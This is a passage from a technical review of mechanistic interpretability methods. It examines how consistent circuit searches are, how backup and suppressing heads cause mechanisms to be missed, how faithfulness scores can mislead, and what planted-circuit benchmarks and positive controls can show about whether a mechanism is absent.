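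Circuits from the Llama models were less consistent than those from GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference. Llama-3.2-1B is roughly ten times as large as GPT-2 small, but it also has a different architecture and training data, so size may not explain the difference. Makou and colleagues provide better evidence about size by comparing models within the Pythia family. When they ran ACDC three times on similar prompts, 68% to 73% of edges appeared in all three circuits for Pythia-70M, but only 21% to 27% did for Pythia-1.4B.

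### Different edges that do the same work

Those repeated searches were part of a larger test of whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again. The model should then predict the target. They drew the words from a single frequency band in each of four conditions and mixed the bands in a fifth, the control. For each condition, they ran ACDC on three samples of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

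Pairs of circuits from the same model had a Jaccard overlap of 0.37 to 0.79. The overlap was higher within a band than between bands, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. Someone who ran one search on common words and another on rare words might conclude that the model copies them differently, when most of the difference would come from repeating the search.

The circuits also worked on a different sample of prompts from the same band, with 99% to 102% of their accuracy on the prompts used to find them. In the four larger models, Makou and colleagues found that the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

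A stricter core, made only of edges found in all five conditions, did much worse. It recovered 67% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-160M and 14% in Pythia-1.4B. One would expect this if the larger model has several routes for the same signal, since every circuit needs one of them but the searches don't always keep the same one.

Makou and colleagues call the pattern "phantom specialization" because circuits appear to specialise in a frequency band when they don't. To test this, they took the strict core and added edges they describe as specific to one band. The added edges helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band they came from. However, the gains equal the entire gap between the core and the full circuits, so the test seems to have added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including those it shares with some other bands. The result is therefore better evidence that whole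 circuits transfer between bands than that band-specific edges do.

Transfer also depended on direction. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on low-frequency words reached 92% accuracy on high-frequency words, but circuits found on high-frequency words reached only 72% on low-frequency words. The low-frequency circuits were slightly larger and contained more of the other circuits' edges. A smaller circuit can therefore belong to the same mechanism but lack edges required for harder inputs.

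Makou and colleagues also had no positive control. They wanted a case in which the model used two mechanisms, to check that their tests would detect it, but the models got 0% right on the reversed copying task they tried. The shared edges included many from previous-token heads and, in the larger models, induction heads, the standard mechanism for copying. This supports the view that the models use a single mechanism for the task studied, but other tasks could have several.

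### Testing edges or whole components

Whether these differences show up depends on how researchers isolate the circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes only two of those connections (edges). An edge-level test keeps the head's clean signal on those two edges and corrupts it on the other 48. A source-level test keeps the clean signal on all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit.

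In the source-level test, edges that the search left out therefore contribute to the circuit's score. Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the strict core. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy was about 0.12 at edge level and 0.97 at source level. The gap was smaller in the other models, but still 0.22 in Pythia-70M.

Two circuits with the same heads but different edges can get identical source-level scores. A circuit can also score highly while missing part of the computation. Source-level results still help identify which components matter, but they can't show that the edges in the diagram are sufficient.

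### Changing the search settings

The experiments on copying used the same search algorithm and threshold for every model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what happens when two competent analysts choose different settings. The EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, motivated the question. A circuit would be poor evidence for that documentation if another analyst could easily reach a different conclusion.

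Mahale studied the name task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices, including the objective, the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the prompts. Every option came from published software. Just over half of the 15,840 usable combinations produced no circuit that met the required score. The other 7,561 produced circuits of between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a third of these circuits had only 10. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges.

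A fixed set of rules then turned each circuit into a short statement about where the computation happens and how many components it uses. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the computation happens in the early layers and uses many components. The next most common (28%) was that it happens in the late layers and uses few components.

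Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, statements only about layers differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching sizes. The searches therefore find something about the model, but not enough for analysts to agree reliably. Of the choices, the evaluation metric mattered most. Fixing it lowered the overall disagreement from 73% to 59%, while fixing the random seed that selected the prompts lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points.

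Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed, by both being right or both being wrong, on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' successes were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's result was 0.0146, so the circuits agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

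### Do the two results conflict?

Mahale presents the low kappa as an answer to phantom specialization, on the grounds that interchangeable circuits should succeed on the same prompts. But the two studies compare different circuits in different ways:

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models and task | Five Pythia models, copying random words | GPT-2 small, completing a name |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Search settings and prompts |
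| Search method | Mainly ACDC | Methods related to EAP |
| Main test of function | Whether a circuit works on another condition's prompts | Whether two circuits get the same prompts right, beyond chance |

The quality of the circuits differs too. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Circuits that can't do the task wouldn't be expected to succeed on the same prompts, so their low kappa is little evidence of different mechanisms.

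Mahale's largest circuits were about 95% accurate, but their kappa was below 0.05. With circuits this accurate, kappa depends almost entirely on a few mistakes. Two circuits that each get 95% of prompts right, with unrelated mistakes, agree on 90.5% of prompts and have a kappa of zero. Some of the mistakes in Mahale's circuits may come from edges that the search left out rather than from the model. A low kappa therefore means that the circuits fail on different prompts, which isn't enough to show that the model has different mechanisms.

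The agreement between the Pythia circuits needs the same correction for chance. For the four larger models, Makou and colleagues report that circuits from different bands agreed on 83% to 93% of prompts. But two circuits with 92% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 85%. The Pythia circuits might also have a low kappa, even though they work on each other's prompts.

Both results can therefore be right. Different circuits can each be good enough for the same task, and analysts who use different settings get circuits they would describe differently. A more direct test would take accurate circuits found with different settings and make the same change to each step they supposedly share. If the circuits describe one mechanism, each change should have the same effect in every circuit.

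### Certifying the stable part of a circuit

One practical response is to repeat the search and keep only what recurs. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges found in a majority of them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee applies to any search algorithm whose result doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

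Their method deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability $p$, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes an edge or neuron in the certified circuit if, with high statistical confidence, that component's true selection rate exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 95%. If the component's exclusion rate passes the same threshold, the method certifies the component as excluded. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

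The guarantee follows from how little one example can influence the vote. If $p$ is 0.6, a newly added example appears in only 40% of the runs, so it can lower an edge's selection rate by at most 40 percentage points. An edge selected in 95% of runs would still have a majority, at 55%. Two new examples could affect 64% of runs, which is enough to overturn the majority. In general, the majority survives $r$ edits as long as $p^r$ is greater than $1.5-\tau$, which gives

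$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

An edit can be an addition, a deletion or a replacement. Anani and colleagues' guarantee covers one edit in their main image experiments and between 8 and 59 edits in GPT-2 small, depending on the task.

The stated guarantee is that the certified circuit stays unchanged, but the proof covers only the majority vote. The edge that fell from 95% to 55% would keep its majority but fall below the 95% threshold. Someone who repeated the whole procedure on the edited dataset could therefore get an abstention for that edge, and a smaller circuit.

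Guarantees that cover many edits also require very small samples. The guarantee for 59 edits used a deletion probability of 99% on a dataset of 100 prompts, so each run had about one prompt on average. An edge must matter on almost any prompt to pass this test, so edges needed only for some kinds of prompt will fail it.

In GPT-2 small, certification made circuits smaller without lowering accuracy. On the name task, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy on held-out prompts with 13% of the model's edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. In an image classifier, certified circuits scored 95% on familiar images, compared with 83% for ordinary ones.

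The gains on unfamiliar images are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. But the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labelled everything "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The large gap in accuracy also means that the circuits aren't reproducing the model's behaviour on those images.

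Voting can also remove necessary edges. If the model needs either edge X or edge Y, and the search picks each in half the runs, neither passes the threshold, so the certified circuit lacks both. Researchers would notice this only if they tested the finished circuit on its own.

The guarantee covers edits to the dataset while the model, the search algorithm and its settings stay fixed. It doesn't establish that the circuit is correct or unique, and a different algorithm could produce another certified circuit for the same model. It also doesn't cover retraining, so a certificate for Model A provides no information about Model B. Certifying a circuit in each model could still make the comparison clearer, because differences between the circuits would be less likely to come from the choice of prompts.

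## How can a search miss a mechanism that exists?

Repeated circuit searches can give consistent results and still miss part of a mechanism. Most known cases come from one task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

### Components that cover for each other

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed all three at once, the margin between the scores for "Mary" and "John" fell, to their surprise, by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers.

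A small example shows why backups are hard to find. Suppose heads X and Y can each deliver the name, and the model needs only one of them. The output is 1 if the name arrives and 0 if it doesn't:

| Starting prompt | Intervention | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 1 |
| Clean | Corrupt X | 1 |
| Clean | Corrupt Y | 1 |
| Clean | Corrupt both | 0 |
| Corrupted | None | 0 |
| Corrupted | Restore X | 1 |
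| Corrupted | Restore Y | 1 |

When two heads can each do the same job, corrupting one head at a time makes it look as if neither matters. ACDC would keep only one of them, as it does with redundant edges. Testing pairs would expose both heads, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million triples. Even testing triples may not be enough, since removing three name mover heads did not stop the model from copying the name.

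The last two rows of the table suggest a test that takes less compute: start from the corrupted prompt and restore one head at a time. This test has the opposite weakness, because restoring X or Y alone does nothing if the model needs both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined the two tests. Removing the combined circuits from GPT-2 small did more damage than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, so fewer substitutes were left in the rest of the model. The combined circuits also varied less across 30 seeds of the search.

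Restoring heads can still miss a backup that is dormant on the clean prompt, because its clean activation doesn't contain the name and copying that activation into the corrupted run restores nothing. To find such a backup, researchers have to disable the main heads and then search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a check in four models. After the original circuit was deleted, a second search with EAP-IG found almost nothing that could do the task. The paper notes that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many edges or if finding it required a different search objective.

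### Signs of repair

Researchers can find evidence of backups by comparing two measures of a head's importance. The direct effect is how much the head's own output raises the score of the correct token. The ablation effect is how much removing the head changes that score, including any response from later parts of the model. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the score by only 0.2, so later parts must have made up the other 0.3.

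McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the effect of ablation. They had expected the reverse, since removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and that Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing backups.

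Some repair comes from rescaling rather than a hidden mechanism. Before producing its output, a transformer rescales the residual stream according to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this explains up to about 30% of the repair. They also found that repair on ordinary text is usually incomplete and varies widely between tokens. Since a few components matter far more than the rest, they expect searches to misjudge mainly the borderline ones.

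Repair can even happen inside a single attention head, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. A head's attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose it gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose information is worth 1, 1 and 0. If an intervention blocks the first position, its weight moves to the second, and the output is unchanged. The gradient misses the first position too:

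$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k(g_j-g_k)$$

Here $z$ is the model's output score, $a_j$ is the attention score for position $j$ before conversion into a weight, $s_j$ is the weight, and $g_j$ is how strongly the output responds to that weight. For the first position, the gradient is $0.5\times[0.5\times(1-1)+0\times(1-0)]=0$, so a gradient-based search such as EAP would overlook the components that direct attention there. Edin and colleagues flatten the weights when they compute the gradient. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for the first position is 0.08, so the search can detect it.

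Gradients can also misjudge a component that has no backup. *AtP* (2024) describes components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the true effects are +1.0 and −0.7 but the gradient puts the second at −1.0, the component appears to do nothing. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a warning score for such errors:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

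where $\delta$ is the change in the component's activation, $H$ measures how the gradient itself changes, and $\hat\Delta$ is the gradient's estimate of the effect. When $\tilde R$ is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. The score applies to interventions on one component at a time, so it wouldn't reveal that X and Y matter only together.

### Components that lower the right answer

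Wang and colleagues also found two heads that lower the score of "Mary". A search for components that improve performance will miss these heads, even though they affect the model's output.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these heads on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will be repeated. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. In the name task, however, the right answer is a repeated word, so this generally useful head lowers the right answer's score.

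Suppression can also make helpful heads look weak. Suppose a name mover adds 1.0 to the right answer's score and a later head responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the name mover also removes that response, so the score falls by only 0.3. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and attributed 39% of the repair that followed to the two suppressing heads.

Whether a search keeps such heads depends on how researchers measure faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

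$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the margin between two answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the helpful components produce a margin of 5, the suppressing ones reduce it to 4, and the ablated model has a margin of 0. A circuit with only the helpful components then has a faithfulness of 5/4, or 1.25.

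Mueller and colleagues propose two metrics, calculated over a range of circuit sizes. The first increases with faithfulness, so this circuit would score better than a complete one. The second measures how far faithfulness is from 1, so the extra 0.25 would count as an error. A faithfulness well above 1 can therefore be a sign that a circuit lacks suppressing components.

### Information that no single direction captures

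Researchers often look for a property with a probe, a classifier trained to read the property from hidden states. A linear probe can use only one direction, which may not be enough. Suppose a model represents the hours 1 to 12 as points on a circle, much as some networks do in modular addition. Each point identifies its hour and therefore whether that hour is even. But even and odd hours alternate around the circle, so no straight line puts more than 7 of the 12 on the correct side. A researcher who saw a linear probe perform this poorly might conclude that the information is absent.

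A non-linear probe could get all 12 right, so a large gap between the two kinds of probe suggests a non-linear encoding. The gap doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a flexible probe could memorise the 12 points. Probes detect correlations rather than causes, which Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem. The next step would be to move a hidden state from one hour's point to another's and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match the new hour.

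Information can also be spread too thinly for a search to find. If 100 neurons each contribute 1% of a model's performance, a search that drops anything contributing less than 2% will drop them all. A researcher can spot this when removing a group does much more damage than the individual removals suggest. Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP after the first from GPT-2 small without much harm to its performance on the name task, but the model failed when they removed all of them together. The information could be thinly spread across these MLPs, or the MLPs could back each other up.

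The choice of unit can also hide a mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations span several layers, so a search within one layer would find only part of such a representation. Similarly, an SAE that lacks a particular latent may have divided the same information among other latents.

### Prompts that never reveal the mechanism

A search can only find what differs between the prompts it uses. Every sentence in the name task repeats a name, so a head that signals a repeated name may have nearly the same activation each time. Replacing that activation with its average over these sentences would change little, and the search would drop the head. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over sentences with three different names.

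A search can also miss mechanisms, or other uses of a known one, that appear only in sentences the dataset lacks. Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that the right answer, "Mary", appeared twice, as "John" already did. GPT-2 small then favoured "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. Repeating "John" in the extra sentence instead gave only 0.4%, so the longer text wasn't the cause. The heads that normally steer attention away from "John" also attended to the second "Mary", which the original sentences didn't contain.

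Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers sometimes move names on a wider range of text, even without any ablation. They may therefore be ordinary name-copying heads that this task doesn't use, rather than dedicated backups.

### Scores that favour the worse circuit

Even when a search has found a good circuit, the faithfulness score may lead researchers to choose a worse one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same search method, using tasks from four earlier circuit studies of pretrained language models. For each pair, they checked which circuit had the better faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence from the full model's output probabilities. They also checked which did better on new prompts, usually judged by whether its answers matched the full model's.

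The table gives the share of pairs in which the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts. The figures in brackets show how many percentage points worse it did on average in those pairs. Edge-SP is a method that learns which edges to keep.

| Search method | Signals from another prompt | Signals set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) |
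| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With signals from another prompt, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, but that circuit was usually only one or two points worse. Setting signals to zero instead made these errors more common and sometimes much larger.

In some of these cases, two reasonable measures disagree. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% scores much better on KL divergence than one that gives them 99% and 1%, because its probabilities are closer to the model's. But the second circuit scores better on a count of matching answers, because it ranks "Mary" first, as the model does.

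Geng and colleagues argue that another cause is "context distortion". Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it is robust to the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts, and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 of the pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both sets. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they considered was enough.

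This is good evidence that rankings depend on the replaced signals, but weaker evidence that restoring context gives the correct ranking, because the researchers could try up to 50 restorations per pair and count any success. Applying the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs would show how often they reverse a correct ranking. The test on new prompts also replaced signals outside the circuit, so it couldn't measure the circuit's quality independently of the altered context. If a ranking changes with the type of ablation, ranking circuits by that score may select the wrong one.

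### Circuits that reproduce only the successes

A circuit can match a model's average performance and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues built a smaller version of their 26-head circuit that left out the backup and suppressing heads. Its average margin between the two names differed from the full model's by 0.1, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46, so the less complete circuit matched the model more closely on this measure.

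To test whether the 26-head circuit was complete, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared their performance. If the model has a backup that the circuit lacks, it will do better than the circuit. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the difference in performance between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin.

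Mistakes provide another test. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits for the name task give the same wrong answers as GPT-2 small. With average activations in place of everything outside the circuit, four circuits had these results:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
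| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The model was wrong on only 0.9% of prompts, so the 26-head circuit agreed with it on nearly 99% of prompts despite failing to reproduce most of its errors. The three automated searches had aimed to match the model's full output probabilities, including on prompts it got wrong, but this didn't solve the problem.

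Errors are often close calls, where a small difference between circuit and model can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with equally close correct answers. This narrowed several gaps on multiple-choice science questions, but a gap remained for every circuit in the name task. An EAP-IG circuit didn't have this problem on a task about completing Python documentation, where it matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

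Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the 26-head circuit was missing. They restored 63 outputs of particular heads at particular positions and tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of these errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With random additions of a similar kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing it towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

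Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. Replacing the information about the original object, such as a bone, with information about a snack returned the circuit to the right name in 107 of 137 cases. Part of the object's influence passed through the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. The original circuit contained those heads but lacked some of the inputs that make them steer attention wrongly.

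### Tasks chosen because they are easy to study

The name task dominates this evidence partly because it is convenient. Wang and colleagues chose it because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it again because the answer is one token, success is easy to score, the sentences are easy to vary, and earlier work provides a circuit for comparison. Mueller and colleagues chose two of their benchmark's four tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not.

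Studying only tasks that models perform well can hide the failures researchers need to find. Zhang and colleagues left out two of the benchmark's tasks because the models made only seven and five errors on them, too few to test whether a circuit reproduces mistakes. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally perform a task well before mechanistic analysis is meaningful. Choosing tasks this way favours training runs that succeeded, so researchers learn less about runs that failed or learned only part of a task.

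Researchers have mostly used search methods to study short answers, fixed sentence patterns and behaviours with a simple algorithm that they could guess in advance. Success on these tasks probably overstates the chance of finding an unfamiliar mechanism in a task that nobody knows how to break into steps.

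## What evidence can show that a mechanism is absent?

A search that finds nothing is evidence that a mechanism is absent only to the extent that the search would have found the mechanism if it were present. A search's detection power is the probability that it finds a mechanism that is present.

Suppose a researcher searches 200 models for an induction head. Half of them have one, and the search never reports a head that isn't there. With a detection power of 0.8, the search finds the head in 80 of the 100 models that have it. The other 20 give null results, as do the 100 models without the head, so a model with a null result lacks the head with probability 100/120, or 0.83. With a power of 0.3, there are 170 null results and the probability is 100/170, or 0.59, little better than the 0.5 before the search.

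Bayes' rule gives the same answers:

$$P(\text{absent}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{absent})+(1-\text{power})\,P(\text{present})}$$

Confidence that a mechanism is absent also depends on how often it forms. If it forms in only one training run in ten, a model lacks it with probability 0.90 before anyone searches, and a null result from a search with power 0.3 raises this only to 0.93. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the formation rate, and estimating that rate requires many seeds.

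Repeating a weak search helps only if its failures are independent. Ten independent searches with a power of 0.3 would all miss a mechanism 3% of the time, so ten null results would raise the probability of absence from 0.5 to 0.97. But suppose the method always finds 30% of such mechanisms and can never find the rest, perhaps because they have backups. Ten searches then miss the same mechanisms as one search, and the probability of absence stays at 0.59, its value after the first null result.

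Some claims of absence include no estimate of power. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), a paper on circuit tracing, leaves GPT-2 small out of a multiple-choice task "because there is no circuit in the model for it". If the basis for this claim is that GPT-2 small can't answer such questions, the evidence supports the narrower claim that nothing in the model reliably produces right answers to them.

### Inputs where a shortcut gives the wrong answer

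Researchers can run behavioural tests without searching for circuits, by choosing inputs on which the general mechanism and the suspected shortcut give different answers, as Chou and Hoang did with their 2,048 number sequences. If a model gets a wide range of these right, it has something better than the shortcut, even if nobody has found it. If it always gives the shortcut's answer, the general mechanism isn't controlling its output on those inputs.

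The number of test inputs limits how much a failure can show. With no right answers out of 10, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). With none out of 300, that upper limit falls below 1%.

Wrong answers alone can't show whether a mechanism is absent or overridden by other parts of the model, or which step went wrong. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, laid out binary multiplication on a grid where each step involves only neighbouring cells. Six kinds of network learned single steps on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and all got every training step right. To multiply, a network had to apply its step repeatedly. Five, including the transformers, fell to 0% accuracy on longer numbers. The sixth, a 321-parameter network that sees only neighbouring cells, was still perfect at 4,096 bits.

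Testing the steps of a task separately supports a more precise conclusion than testing only the whole task. The five failed networks had learned the right step for small grids but couldn't repeat it reliably on larger ones. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention patterns learned on small grids turning into noise as the grid grows. A test of only final answers on long numbers would suggest that the five networks had learned nothing about multiplication.

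### A successful model as a positive control

A null result means more when the same test has found the mechanism in a comparable model. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) compares two transformers of the same size, each with two layers of four heads. Both were trained on 80,800 problems multiplying two four-digit numbers. One saw only the problems and answers. The other also saw the intermediate steps at first, but Bai and colleagues removed more of them in each round of training until none were left.

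The model that had seen the steps got 100% of new problems right, and the model that hadn't got about 1%. A network of this size can therefore do the task, so size doesn't explain the failure. The failed model still got 81% of individual digits right. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one early, and the third-lowest later, but it never learned the four in between.

Those middle digits depend on many pairs of input digits. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the input digits, counted from the units, the running sum at place $k$ is

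$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+r_{k-1}$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the place below. The answer's digit is the last digit of $\hat c_k$, and the rest is carried. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, or 4. The answer is 408.

Bai and colleagues looked for this computation in both models by changing one input digit at a time and measuring the effect on the scores for each output digit. They also trained linear probes to read the running sum from the hidden states. In the successful model, the input digits had the effects that multiplication requires, and the probes were much more accurate than in the failed model. In the failed model, earlier input digits didn't have the required effects on the middle digits of the answer.

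Without the successful model as a control, the probes' poor results could mean that a linear probe can't read running sums from this kind of network. The successful model shows that it can, at least when the network stores them as that model does. The same tests could still miss a different mechanism. Bai and colleagues trained a third model with an extra loss that trained two heads to represent the running sum, and it reached 99% accuracy. It used a similar mechanism, but one of its heads attended to all the necessary digits at once. A search for the exact attention pattern of the first successful model might have missed that head.

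The third model is also the best evidence that the failed model lacked the running sum, because supplying it fixed the problem. Bai and colleagues don't report repeating the comparison with other seeds, though a 12-layer model trained only on problems and answers also got about 1% right.

Wei disputes their explanation that the model failed because ordinary training doesn't lead transformers to learn dependencies between distant digits. Wei argues that those dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and processing them with a transformer, not from multiplication itself. Both could be right, since Wei accepts that the dependencies are real in that format. The dispute doesn't affect the evidence that the failed model lacks the running sum, because a positive control can support a claim of absence without settling its cause.

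### Measuring detection power with planted circuits

To measure how often a search misses circuits, researchers need models whose circuits they already know. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to get provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Researchers can instead plant known circuits in a model.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, built 86 small transformers this way. For 85 of them, they started with a short program, such as one that computes how often a certain token has appeared so far, and compiled it into a transformer. They then matched the compiled transformer's components to components of a new transformer and trained the new one to meet two conditions. Swapping a matched component's activation between two inputs had to have the same effect on the output as in the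 compiled transformer, and swapping any other component's activation had to leave the answer unchanged. They trained the 16 main models until both conditions were always met on held-out inputs.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran three search methods on those 16 models: the gradient-based EAP and EAP-IG, and their own CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components, without making interventions.

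| Method | Average share of true edges found | Models where it found no true edge |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 30% | 6 of 16 |
| EAP-IG | 49% | 1 of 16 |
| CircuitLasso | 40% | 4 of 16 |

Missed edges made up 72% to 81% of each method's errors, so an edge's absence from one of these circuits is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Detection power depends on what counts as finding the mechanism. EAP-IG found at least one true edge in 15 of the 16 models, a power of 0.94 for detecting that a mechanism is present. But on average it recovered no more than 75% of the true edges in any model, so its power to recover a whole circuit was close to zero.

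The three methods also failed together in one model, where all of them missed all three true edges and added two wrong ones. Even when several methods do equally well elsewhere, their joint failure to find an edge is not strong evidence that it is absent. Methods that miss different things are more useful together. Makou and colleagues report that, on the name task in GPT-2 small, different combinations of method and metric find different parts of the known circuit, and none finds all of it.

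Other ways of scoring the same kind of benchmark make searches look stronger. Tan and colleagues trained a network on some planted circuits to predict the edges of others, and it reached a median AUROC of 0.946. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. But in a model with 1,000 edges, of which 10 are true, a typical true edge would still rank below about 50 false ones at this AUROC, so a researcher who kept only the top 10 edges would miss most of the circuit.

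Planted circuits also show how often the faithfulness score picks the wrong candidate. Geng and colleagues compared circuits planted in ten of these models with altered versions of the same size. When they replaced the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, the score preferred the circuit that did worse on new prompts in 0% to 9% of comparisons, depending on the task. When they set those signals to zero, the range was 0% to 77%. In one task, the wrongly preferred circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the rejected ones. Searching through more candidates wouldn't correct this, because the same faulty score would still be used to choose among them.

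### Are planted circuits too easy to find?

The main objection to these benchmarks is that planted circuits are cleaner than learned ones. Each model is very small and does only one task. Training stops components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, which removes the backup heads that make circuits in GPT-2 hard to find. Gupta and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to larger models, but argue that a method that fails on these small models won't work on state-of-the-art ones.

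The benchmark's detection power may not be the upper limit assumed in that argument, because planting a circuit could also make some searches harder. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the planted models, possibly because of the training method, and suggest this as a reason for EAP's poor results. EAP might therefore do better on an ordinary model with an equally simple circuit. The planted circuits also weren't fully isolated, since components outside them affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero, an intervention they hadn't used in training.

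Researchers can make planted circuits more realistic by building in the difficulties they expect in the model they are studying, such as a second head that takes over when the first fails. The measured power would then apply to mechanisms with backups, though probably still not to mechanisms nobody has thought of.

### Tests that a circuit passes when they find nothing

Once a search has produced a circuit, researchers may want to claim that the rest of the model contributes nothing to the task. This is also a claim of absence. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned it into a statistical test, along with two related claims:

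- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score.
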